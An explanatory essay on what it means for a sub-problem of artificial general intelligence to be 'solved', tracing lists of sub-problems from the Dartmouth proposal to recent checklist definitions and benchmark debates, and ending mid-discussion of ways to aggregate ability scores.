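# When is a sub-problem of artificial general intelligence solved?

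## What a sub-problem is, and four meanings of "solved"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability. People who discuss how close it is tend to split it into parts, such as recognizing patterns, planning, or learning an unfamiliar kind of task, and then check off the parts that machines have already mastered. Each part is a sub-problem of AGI. Deciding which parts to check off is harder than it looks. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took a test made up of unfamiliar games and learned them in fewer moves than people typically need. ARC Prize, which makes the test, called this a major milestone, but its staff wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

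Those two statements could mean that learning in an unfamiliar domain is now solved and other sub-problems remain, or that the games tested only part of that ability and it isn't solved. Researchers don't agree on a list of sub-problems or on a standard for calling one solved, and both are needed to choose between these readings.

Forecasts of AGI depend on what counts as solved. A common way to forecast is to list what is missing and guess how long each item will take. The predicted date will be too early if the forecaster crosses an item off too soon, and too late if they refuse to cross anything off.

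### Some terms

People disagree about how to define AGI. ARC Prize reserves the term for a system that can learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do. A more common definition requires a system to match or surpass people on most or all mental tasks, however it acquired the skills. A system might do every existing office job well because its developers trained it on all of them, yet need ten thousand practice rounds to pick up a new card game. It would meet the more common definition but not ARC Prize's. People also disagree about whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert, and whether physical work counts.

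Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using huge amounts of text and other data, to improve the model's outputs. After training, the developers release the model, and the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still use information it receives during a task, which is called in-context learning. For example, if it is given the rules of an invented game and a few sample moves, it may then play sensibly. In-context learning does not change the weights, so the model keeps nothing it learned after the session ends unless other software saved it.

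That other software is part of the harness, the program around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A model on its own only turns input into output, so it cannot play a game without a harness. GPT-6 Astra's score in September depended heavily on which of two harnesses it ran in.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. They usually want to know whether a system generalizes, meaning that it performs well on cases that differ from those in its training. A model trained on much of the internet may well have seen the benchmark's tasks already, and could then score well without generalizing. Test makers therefore use held-out tasks, which they keep from the system and its developers until the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes such a contest, in which 1,455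 teams competed and the best score on a private set of puzzles was 24%. Holding tasks out stops a system from memorizing the answers, but it is less effective against developers who train a system on their own puzzles of the same type.

### Two early lists

The habit of dividing intelligence into parts goes back to the document that gave the field its name, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months on the subject. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one problem in a summer.

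Their proposal has seven headings:

- automatic computers, where they saw the main obstacle as writing good programs, more than the speed or memory of the machines
- programming a computer to use a language
- neuron nets, or how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts
- a theory of the size of a calculation, meaning a way to measure how efficient a method is
- self-improvement
- forming abstractions from sensory and other data
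- randomness and creativity, on the guess that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some well-guided chance

This list is awkward to tick off because its items are different kinds of things. A theory of the size of a calculation is mathematics, and one would finish it by proving theorems. Neuron nets are a technique. Using a language is an ability, and McCarthy and colleagues did not specify how well a machine must use one before anyone could cross that item off.

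Six years later, Minsky (1961), one of the four proposers, divided the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. All five areas face the same difficulty, which is that there can be too many possible answers to try. If a problem is well defined, meaning that there is a systematic way to check a proposed answer, a machine can in principle solve it by trying every possible answer until one passes. "In one sense all such problems are trivial," Minsky wrote. But he estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve some 10⁴⁰ move choices (a 1 followed by 40 zeros), and through a game of chess some 10¹²⁰. He reckoned that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to explore every path in chess.

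So the machine has to search less, and Minsky's other areas are mostly ways of doing that. With pattern recognition, it sorts problems into kinds and applies each method only where that method is likely to work. With learning, it uses earlier experience to decide where to look first. With planning, it analyses the problem beforehand and replaces the original search with a much smaller one. With induction, the most ambitious of the five, it builds a model of its surroundings, which Minsky thought it would need to handle broad classes of problems.

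These areas depend on one another. Minsky thought simple learning systems were useful only when situations recur, and that by themselves they "cannot cope with any significant novelty". They need pattern recognition to link a new case to old ones. Learning in a new domain, which many people now list as one sub-problem, therefore falls under at least two of Minsky's areas, learning and pattern recognition, and probably under induction too. Minsky presented the division into five areas as "convenient", not as a discovery about the mind. There was no generally accepted theory of intelligence on which to base a better one.

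### Four meanings, and two board games

Even with an agreed list, "solved" can mean at least four things.

- **Solved in principle**: someone has written down a correct procedure, though it may need unlimited computing power.
- **Solved by a known method**: researchers have a workable technique and understand why it works.
- **Solved on a test**: a system reaches a stated level, usually the human one, on a stated test.
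- **Solved in use**: systems do the thing dependably under the varied conditions of real work.

A problem can be solved in one of these senses for decades while it stays open in another. Chess is the standard example. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The rules guarantee that each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The machine would then work backward from the endings, assuming that each side always picks its best option, until it knew the value of every move available now.

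That procedure is correct, but nobody can run it. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move and one reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon calculated that a machine checking a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years. So chess was already solved in principle in 1950, even though the real chess machine Shannon cited, built in 1914, played only the ending of king and rook against king.

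Shannon then gave up on perfect play and aimed for a program about as strong as a good human player. The program would look a few moves ahead, score the resulting positions with a rough formula (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, one for a pawn, plus small adjustments for factors such as mobility), and choose the move that left the opponent's best reply least damaging. It is easy to see why this works, since play gets stronger as the program looks further ahead and the formula improves.

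In 1997 the IBM machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion. Its designers, including Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited several things, including a chip they had built for chess search, many processors working in parallel, a complex scoring formula and a database of grandmaster games. This is recognizably Shannon's method, with far more computing power and years of refinement. Chess was now solved by a known method and solved on a test, which was a six-game match against one man. Nobody had found out whether White can force a win, and a decade later Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, expected that question to stay open for a long time.

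Checkers had a longer history of premature announcements. In 1963 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a single game against a capable player. The story grew as people retold it, until some claimed that checkers was solved, when it was still far from solved. The program Chinook, which Schaeffer's group began in 1989, narrowly lost a title match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley fell ill during the 1994 rematch, withdrew, and died some months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but because the rematch was never finished and Tinsley had died, no tournament could show whether Chinook was better than he had been.

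Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program can at least draw against any opponent. They first computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them, by working backward from the end of the game. Then they searched forward from the opening until every line of play that mattered reached a position whose result they already knew. The forward search covered only about 10¹⁴ of the 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, because good search methods let them rule out most lines without examining them.

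Even this is a "weak solution", which covers only play from the starting position. A "strong solution" would give the result for every possible position, and the team thought that was unlikely to come soon. The date when machines solved checkers may therefore be given as 1963, 1996 or 2007. The last two are each right in some sense of "solved", but 1963 is wrong.

Board games are less useful as examples of the fourth meaning, solved in use. The rules and the board are the same in a title match and in a café, so a program that wins in one place will win in the other. In most work, conditions vary more. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules drawn from human specialists, could handle restricted versions of hard problems but failed when something came up that their builders hadn't foreseen.

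Success at one sub-problem also does not carry over to its neighbours. A machine can play chess well, for example, without being able to learn to play it well. Shannon, writing in *Scientific American* in February 1950, thought a machine might well beat its designer at chess, but said its chief weakness was that "it will not learn by its mistakes."

### AI-complete problems

Shannon hoped that a good solution to chess would help researchers attack more important problems. Researchers expected much more from a solution to some other tasks, which they called AI-complete because they thought nobody could solve them without solving everything else as well.

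The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", from the mathematical theory of how hard problems are. In that theory, a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be converted into it quickly. A fast method for that one problem would give a fast method for all of them. The entry *AI-complete* (1993) in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, has two examples: seeing as well as a human, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. According to the entry, such tasks may look modular, but every attempt to solve them had so far failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to require. The 1996 version repeats this claim with the year changed.

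There was a decent argument behind the label, and translation illustrates it best. To translate "the boy put a bat in his bag" into German, a translator has to choose between the word for the animal and the word for the club. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, so the translator has to know something about boys, bags and bats. The next sentence might be about tax law or childbirth, so there seems to be no limit to what a translator may need to know. According to the entry *AI-complete* on the forum LessWrong, understanding arbitrary language seems to require broad general knowledge.

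But the analogy with mathematics was loose. Theorists can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody could have proved that translation contains the rest of intelligence, because most of the problems involved had no formal definition. Researchers had only failed repeatedly and had no idea of a narrower route. That was weak evidence that no narrower route existed, and for translation one was later found. Programs trained on large collections of translated text learned which words tend to appear together, which is enough to settle most cases like the bat and the bag. People used these programs every day when the programs could do almost nothing else that a human translator can.

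A defender of the label has two replies. One is that "AI-complete" always referred to translating anything at all as well as a skilled human, and a program that copes with ordinary prose hasn't done that. This is fair, but it means that translation was solved in use, for many purposes, well before anyone solved the version that supposedly needed general intelligence. The other reply is that large language models now translate too, and they have the broad knowledge that translation was supposed to require. Perhaps the hardest part of translation did need some general ability, which these models have. If so, the people who called translation AI-complete were right about what the full task requires, and wrong only in thinking that nobody could do most of it without that ability.

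## The view that AGI is a list of research problems, each needing a method

Many researchers now think AGI needs several separate discoveries, and that making one leaves the others about as hard as before. People who called a task AI-complete expected instead that solving it would mean solving everything else too. Researchers who expect separate discoveries count a problem as solved only when a known method solves it. A high test score may be a sign of such a method, but it isn't enough on its own.

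Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, put this view in a strong form. The post appeared in November 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often argue about AI forecasts. It lists six problems that researchers would have to solve first:

- hierarchical planning, or carrying out tasks that contain smaller tasks, which contain smaller ones again. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat.
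- continual learning, where a system goes on learning after its release, as people do
- learning from video. Text comes in words, and a model can give a probability for each possible next word. Video has no such unit, since one pixel means nothing and the possible combinations of pixels are far too many to predict.
- data efficiency, or learning from a handful of examples
- generalization, such as recognizing a cartoon banana after training on 1,000 photographs of bananas
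- reliability, which for some jobs means being right 99.999% of the time and not 90%

The figures on data efficiency come from AlphaStar, a program the AI company DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar couldn't learn the game by trial and error alone, so it first imitated 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play. Bouchard estimates that a person needs a thousand to ten thousand times less play to get equally good. To reach Grandmaster level, AlphaStar then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, at least a thousand times more than a professional could have played by spending every waking hour since birth on the game.

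Bouchard warns against confusing generalization with the ability to do many things. DeepMind's program MuZero can play 57 Atari games, but it couldn't play a 58th without more training. In fact, no single network plays all 57, because DeepMind trained a separate one for each game. The training procedure was the same each time, though, and would probably have produced a decent player for a 58th game. So the procedure was fairly general, even though the players it produced were not. A person who has played 57 games can use what they learned when they play the next one, and Bouchard thinks this ability is missing.

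According to the post, large language models "have made no progress on any of these problems". Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that guessing any further ahead is hopeless because nobody can predict basic science. A companion post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. But if nobody can predict when a discovery will come, it is hard to be 99.9% sure that the needed ones won't come by then.

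### Reading the research instead of the scores

If the list is right, someone who wants to know how close AGI is should look at the research on each problem. Bouchard thinks nobody can quantify how close it is yet, and compares premature attempts to defining happiness as how often a person smiles in a day, which is easy to count but isn't the same as happiness. Researchers should understand what they want to measure before looking for a way to measure it.

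In the comments under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard gave two examples of measurement going wrong. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two older language models, scored well above 100 on IQ tests, but hardly anyone concluded that they were as generally intelligent as a person with that score. IQ tests have poor construct validity for these models, meaning the tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure.

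The other example is object recognition. AI models correctly named objects such as a folding chair 99.6% of the time when the objects were in their usual position, but only 67.1% of the time when they were in an unusual one, such as upside down. People did equally well in both cases. Anyone who had seen only the first figure would have thought the models could reliably recognize a chair.

This is a good reason not to trust a single score, but a weaker reason to rely on an expert's impression of the research, because the experiment that exposed the models' weakness was itself a measurement. Someone suspected that the models depended on the usual viewing angle, rotated the objects and counted the errors. Bouchard could fairly reply that this person had to understand the problem to know what to rotate.

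### Other people's lists

Experts who read the research list different problems. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, set out three challenges in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Machines must learn how the world works mainly by watching it, reason and plan in ways compatible with how neural networks learn, and represent both what they see and what they plan to do at several levels of detail. By 2026 LeCun had given up AGI as a goal because he considers human intelligence specialized rather than general. He would rather aim for systems that adapt quickly to new tasks, and he still expects to build them with world models, the internal models a system uses to predict what will happen next.

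Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now chairs Google DeepMind, had a longer list in January 2025 that included reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistent performance across tasks, and the ability to invent a scientific hypothesis instead of only proving one. By December 2026 he was stressing two gaps. 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of his talk at MIT, lists them as consistency, because systems still get basic questions wrong, and originality, because they can't yet come up with a conjecture on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. A shorter list in a public talk doesn't prove that he thinks the other problems are solved.

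Manyika compiled *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* for AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, and last updated it in June 2023. Most of its ten entries are about safety and society, but one covers the scientific problems on the way to AGI. In this table, a dash means that a list has no such item, not that its author considers the problem solved.

| Problem | Bouchard | LeCun | Hassabis | Manyika |
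|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | yes | yes | 2025 only | – |
| Learning that lasts | continual learning | – | long-term memory, 2025 only | – |
| Learning from video | yes | yes, as learning by watching | – | – |
| Data efficiency | yes | – | – | perhaps, under "use of resources" |
| Generalization | yes | – | – | yes |
| Reliability | yes | – | consistency, 2025 and 2026 | yes, under safety and trust |
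| Reasoning | – | yes | 2025 only | causal reasoning |
| Original hypotheses | – | – | 2025 and 2026 | yes |

No problem is on all four lists. Some of the disagreement is only about how to divide up the problems, since a system that learned well by watching would probably need fewer examples. But Bouchard leaves out originality, which Hassabis has kept on his list throughout.

People who list similar problems can also forecast different dates for AGI. Hassabis and Bouchard both named hierarchical planning, lasting memory and reliability as missing in 2025, yet Hassabis said in January of that year that AGI was probably three to five years away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis had shortened this to two or three. Hassabis and Bouchard disagree much more about how fast researchers solve such problems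 than about what the problems are.

They may also differ about what "solve" means. Manyika uses it to mean solving a problem, making "dramatic advances" on it, or making enough progress to stay well ahead of the difficulties as AI changes. This broad definition is sensible for a programme that funds research, since few grants end in a complete solution. It is not much help to a forecaster, because two people could agree on the facts of the research and still disagree about whether an advance was dramatic.

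### Whether the answers add up

Even if researchers agreed on a list of problems and found a method for each, they might still not have AGI. Allen Newell, a psychologist and one of the founders of AI, had a similar worry about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), he commented on a set of conference papers that he thought were excellent, but he couldn't see how they would ever be combined into an account of the mind.

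He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind handles things one at a time or in parallel. Then he imagined thirty more years of equally good work, with another hundred phenomena and another forty questions. The existing questions gave him little hope, because "matters simply become muddier and muddier". For example, people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report them one ear at a time. Psychologists had spent 18 years and hundreds of papers trying to explain why, and the latest article added yet another explanation.

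Newell blamed two things. First, people can do one task by several methods, so an experimenter who doesn't know which method a person used can't tell what the result means. Second, each study looked at one or two mechanisms and left out what he called the control structure, which determines what runs when. Similarly, someone who knows that a programming language can add and take logarithms, but not how it orders these operations, can't say what programs it can run.

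A list of AI problems can go wrong in the same way. One group might find a method for hierarchical planning that relies on a fixed set of learned skills, while another finds a method for continual learning that keeps changing those skills. Each group would have solved its problem, but nobody could build a system that does both.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental task. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could write a single program for many tasks, such as all those in an intelligence test. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he spent much of his later career on the third, working on a general problem-solving system called Soar until his death in 1992.

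He did not make the same complaint about AI, where he thought results were accumulating because people kept producing "programs that do all that their predecessors did and more besides". It would be useful to add a similar condition to the list view, so that a method counts only if it works inside a system that can still do everything else.

### One problem that researchers say they have solved

Generalization is one item on Bouchard's list, and a narrower version of it has a long history. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that works by arranging symbols has this ability because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules. A neural network might learn one sentence and not the other. Fodor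 and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks were not a workable model of the mind.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in 2018. They generated about 20,000 commands, such as "jump twice and walk left", and paired each with the correct series of actions. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the networks got 99.8% right. Next they trained networks on the word "jump" by itself and on all the commands that didn't contain it, and tested them on combinations like "jump twice". The best network got about 1% right. Both tests used the same set of commands and differed only in which ones were held back from training.

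Five years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They kept a standard network design but changed the training to meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems. Each practice round, or episode, has its own word meanings. The network might see that "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means B B, and have to work out "skip twice". In the next episode "jump" means C, so memorizing its earlier meaning doesn't help. The network can only do well by learning to combine whatever parts it has just seen.

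Training adjusts the network's weights θ to raise p_θ(Y | S, X), the probability the network gives to the correct answer Y after seeing the examples S and the question X. Ordinary training instead raises the probability of correct answers on one fixed task, and a network can often do well on that without combining anything.

Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 episodes, then compared it with 25 people on an invented language of words like "dax" and "fep". After studying 14 examples, the people answered new instructions correctly about 81% of the time. The network was correct about 82% of the time and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. On the old "jump" test, a network trained in this way got more than 99% right.

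*Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) argues that the same approach works on other long-standing problems with neural networks, including catastrophic forgetting, where a network that learns a second task loses the first. Researchers usually train the network on one task at a time and score it only on the current one, so forgetting doesn't lower its score. With meta-learning, each episode contains examples of the first task, then examples of the second, then questions about both, so a network that forgets the first task gets a worse score. Irie and other colleagues tried this with a network whose memory had a fixed size, so that it couldn't store every example. It learned a standard series of handwritten-digit tasks without catastrophic forgetting, which earlier hand-designed methods had failed to do.

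For learning from a few examples, each episode has a handful of labelled images followed by new images to sort, and the labels can change between episodes. Multi-step reasoning fits the pattern more loosely, because the practice is mostly training text that contains worked steps. Irie and Lake think large language models get some practice of all these kinds by accident. For example, a web page may introduce an unfamiliar term and use it in a new combination two paragraphs later, and the model has to predict that later use.

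If this is right, several items on the lists have a common cause, which makes a big difference to forecasts. Suppose six problems each have a one-in-three chance of being solved by some date. The chance that researchers solve all six by then is about 1 in 700 if the problems are independent, but 1 in 3 if one method would solve them all.

But Irie and Lake acknowledge that the method depends on the test resembling the practice. A network that has practised breaking one kind of problem into steps will probably not do so with a very different kind, and they call making these skills carry over an open challenge. Lake and Baroni's network got every item wrong on a test that needed longer answers than it had practised. It can learn a new language only if the type is familiar, so it has the same trouble with a new type of language that MuZero had with a 58th game. Someone also usually has to design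 the episodes by hand.

People who side with Fodor and Pylyshyn can also say that the result doesn't affect the original argument. The two argued that nothing about networks guarantees systematic behaviour, so a network model doesn't explain why people are reliably systematic. They never claimed that nobody could train a network to behave this way, and a network that needs 100,000 rounds of practice is about what they would have expected. Irie and Lake reply that children may get similar practice from everyday life, where it helps to pick up a new word and use it at once. They add that they know of no successful model trained on the kind and amount of experience that a child has. Children learn to talk from millions of words, far fewer than the trillions used to train language models.

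Researchers have a method for systematic generalization, as long as someone has thought to include the right kind of combination in the practice examples. Bouchard's item is mostly about combinations nobody thought to include.

### "No progress", and when to cross something off

Readers of the post objected to the claim that language models had made no progress. One of them, Ben West, offered a bet in which he and Bouchard would each choose a prompt, give both prompts to a video model from 2023 and one from 2025, and ask neutral judges, perhaps strangers in a coffee shop, which videos looked more realistic.

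In the thread under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard counter-offered a bet of $10 to charity on whether models like GPT-5 had made real progress on learning from video by some approach other than predicting pixels. An expert in deep learning would be the judge. Bouchard would almost certainly have won, because developers build those models mainly to predict text. But winning wouldn't have shown much about the other five problems, or about other kinds of AI systems.

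When a reader asked what would count as progress on video, Bouchard suggested V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta that follows LeCun's ideas. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of a video instead of the pixels. The reader then asked what it could do that earlier models couldn't. Bouchard pointed to Meta's description of the results, but said higher scores wouldn't automatically mean progress and the ideas behind the model mattered more.

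Another reader, tobycrisford, brought up OpenAI's o3 model, which had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require spotting a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, took this to mean that AI's ability to handle unfamiliar problems had risen from zero. Bouchard doubted this "zero to one" description. In Bouchard's view, AI systems had shown a tiny amount of generalization since at least 2012, when an image classifier could often recognize a dog in a party hat, and still had only a tiny amount.

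In reply, tobycrisford argued that this doesn't justify the claim of "no progress". If language models could barely generalize, they should have failed the puzzles however much computing power they used. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, but it couldn't check them against the answer. It had to combine them into one guess, which was usually right. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wouldn't have managed that with a trillion attempts. He also thought heavy use of computing power was less damning than heavy use of data, since nobody knows how much computing a human brain does on the same puzzle.

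Bouchard answered that almost any improvement in AI is technically an improvement in generalization, and repeated the old comparison to someone who climbs a tree and is closer to the Moon but no closer to getting there. The comparison works only for people who already believe that the current approach will stop far short of AGI, which is what the two were arguing about. It also conflicts with some evidence by Bouchard's own standard, which counts new methods rather than scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* argued that nobody could have got o3's results by giving GPT-4 more computing power, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. If that is correct, o3 was progress in research as well as a better score. "No progress" was too strong, though "not much progress" might have been defensible.

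The exchange also exposed a bigger gap in the view, which is that Bouchard never says how good a method must be for a problem to come off the list. This is defensible, since scientists often recognize a solution without having agreed on a threshold beforehand. But a forecaster needs a way to tell when a problem is solved, because otherwise the list can stay the same length whatever researchers achieve.

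Bouchard does use low scores as evidence, but not high ones. An earlier post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treats o3's failure on the next, harder set of puzzles as part of a strong case against AGI arriving soon. It makes some sense to weigh failures more heavily, because a system that fails at something people find easy probably lacks an ability, whereas a success might come from memorized answers or a shortcut. But if a score of 3% is evidence that AGI is far off, a score of 90% on the same puzzles must be at least some evidence that it is closer.

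## The view that the list should come from the study of human abilities

Some researchers think psychology can supply both an agreed list of sub-problems and the pass mark that Bouchard's list lacks. Psychologists have spent over a century classifying mental abilities and measuring them in people. On this view, the sub-problems of AGI could be those abilities, and a system would solve one by doing as well as a person on tests of it.

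### How psychologists sort abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. But scores on some tests are more closely correlated than scores on others. For example, a person's vocabulary is a better predictor of how well they read than of how well they can rotate a shape in their head.

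Psychologists use factor analysis to make sense of these patterns. They start with the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Then they look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If two tests share only one factor, and their loadings on it are 0.8 and 0.7, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the measured correlation is much higher, the tests probably share something else, and the analyst adds another factor.

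The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) arranges the results in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The middle level groups related narrow abilities into broad ones, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and the top level is the general factor, g, which they share. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

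*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor, called g, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. It is also stable, since g measured with one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with g measured with another. But psychologists disagree about what causes it. Spearman thought g was a kind of mental energy. Others think scores correlate because each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them, or because abilities help one another develop. If either of the last two accounts is right, g is a useful summary of a person's scores but doesn't cause them.

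### Ten components and two models

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned CHC into a checklist for machines. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The checklist has ten components worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

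| Component (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
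| Long-term memory storage | recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | say which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk, or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | do simple sums or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

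Each component has smaller parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning has five:

- deduction (2 points), with logic puzzles about who must be from Shanghai and hold a master's degree
- induction (4 points), or finding the rule behind a pattern
- theory of mind (2 points). Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know.
- planning (1 point), such as fitting three cities, a meeting with a friend and the available direct flights into a 14-day trip
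- adaptation (1 point), as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person sorts cards by a rule that nobody has told them and learns only whether each choice was right

GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and zero for adaptation. GPT-4 got zero for all five.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples, and leave evaluators to use the best tests available at the time. They deliberately did not publish a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions. They also recommend rewording questions to catch models that have memorized them. But because evaluators choose the tests, two careful graders can give the same model different scores.

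Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models came from seeing and hearing, neither of which the graded version of GPT-4 could do. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, because neither kept what it had learned in one session for the next.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) estimated how hard each of the missing points would be to win. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, because newer models were already improving on them. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, an OpenAI model from May 2024 scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people scored 88.9%. They thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough, perhaps as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an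 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote in a note to readers that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

Those newer models have no official scores, and in August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. The 57% figure is therefore for a model from August 2025 and is a poor guide to AI progress since then.

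### DeepMind's list

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human cognition and didn't compare machines with people carefully enough. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they proposed ten "faculties" taken from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

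An evaluator would first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions in several formats, and an independent party would check the results. Next, a large sample of adults would do the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. The sample would be representative of the population, and everyone in it would have at least finished secondary school. The evaluator would then work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentages, with no overall score.

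This fixes a weakness in the older definition, which names a well-educated adult as the standard but doesn't call for giving the same tasks to a sample of such adults. But Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method only with made-up systems. They considered existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

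The two lists also differ in ways that affect a count of solved problems. Hendrycks and colleagues count mathematics as a tenth of AGI, but it isn't one of DeepMind's faculties. DeepMind includes metacognition, which isn't among the ten components. Speed is one of those components, whereas DeepMind treats it as something to measure across all the faculties. Both groups started from the science of the human mind, so that science evidently doesn't settle what the list should be. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and expect to revise it.

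### Adding up the scores

A high average can hide a missing ability. A system that scores 0 on memory and 90 on each of nine other abilities averages 81, which sounds close to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommended reporting the ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changed the average instead. His argument is that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest one limits the rest and a strong one can't make up for it. He used a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

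AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives low scores more weight. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score.

For the system with nine 90s and a 0, the ordinary average is 81, the average at p = 0.5 is about 73, and the geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0. If the weak ability improves from 0 to 30, the ordinary average rises only to 84, but the geometric mean rises to about 81.

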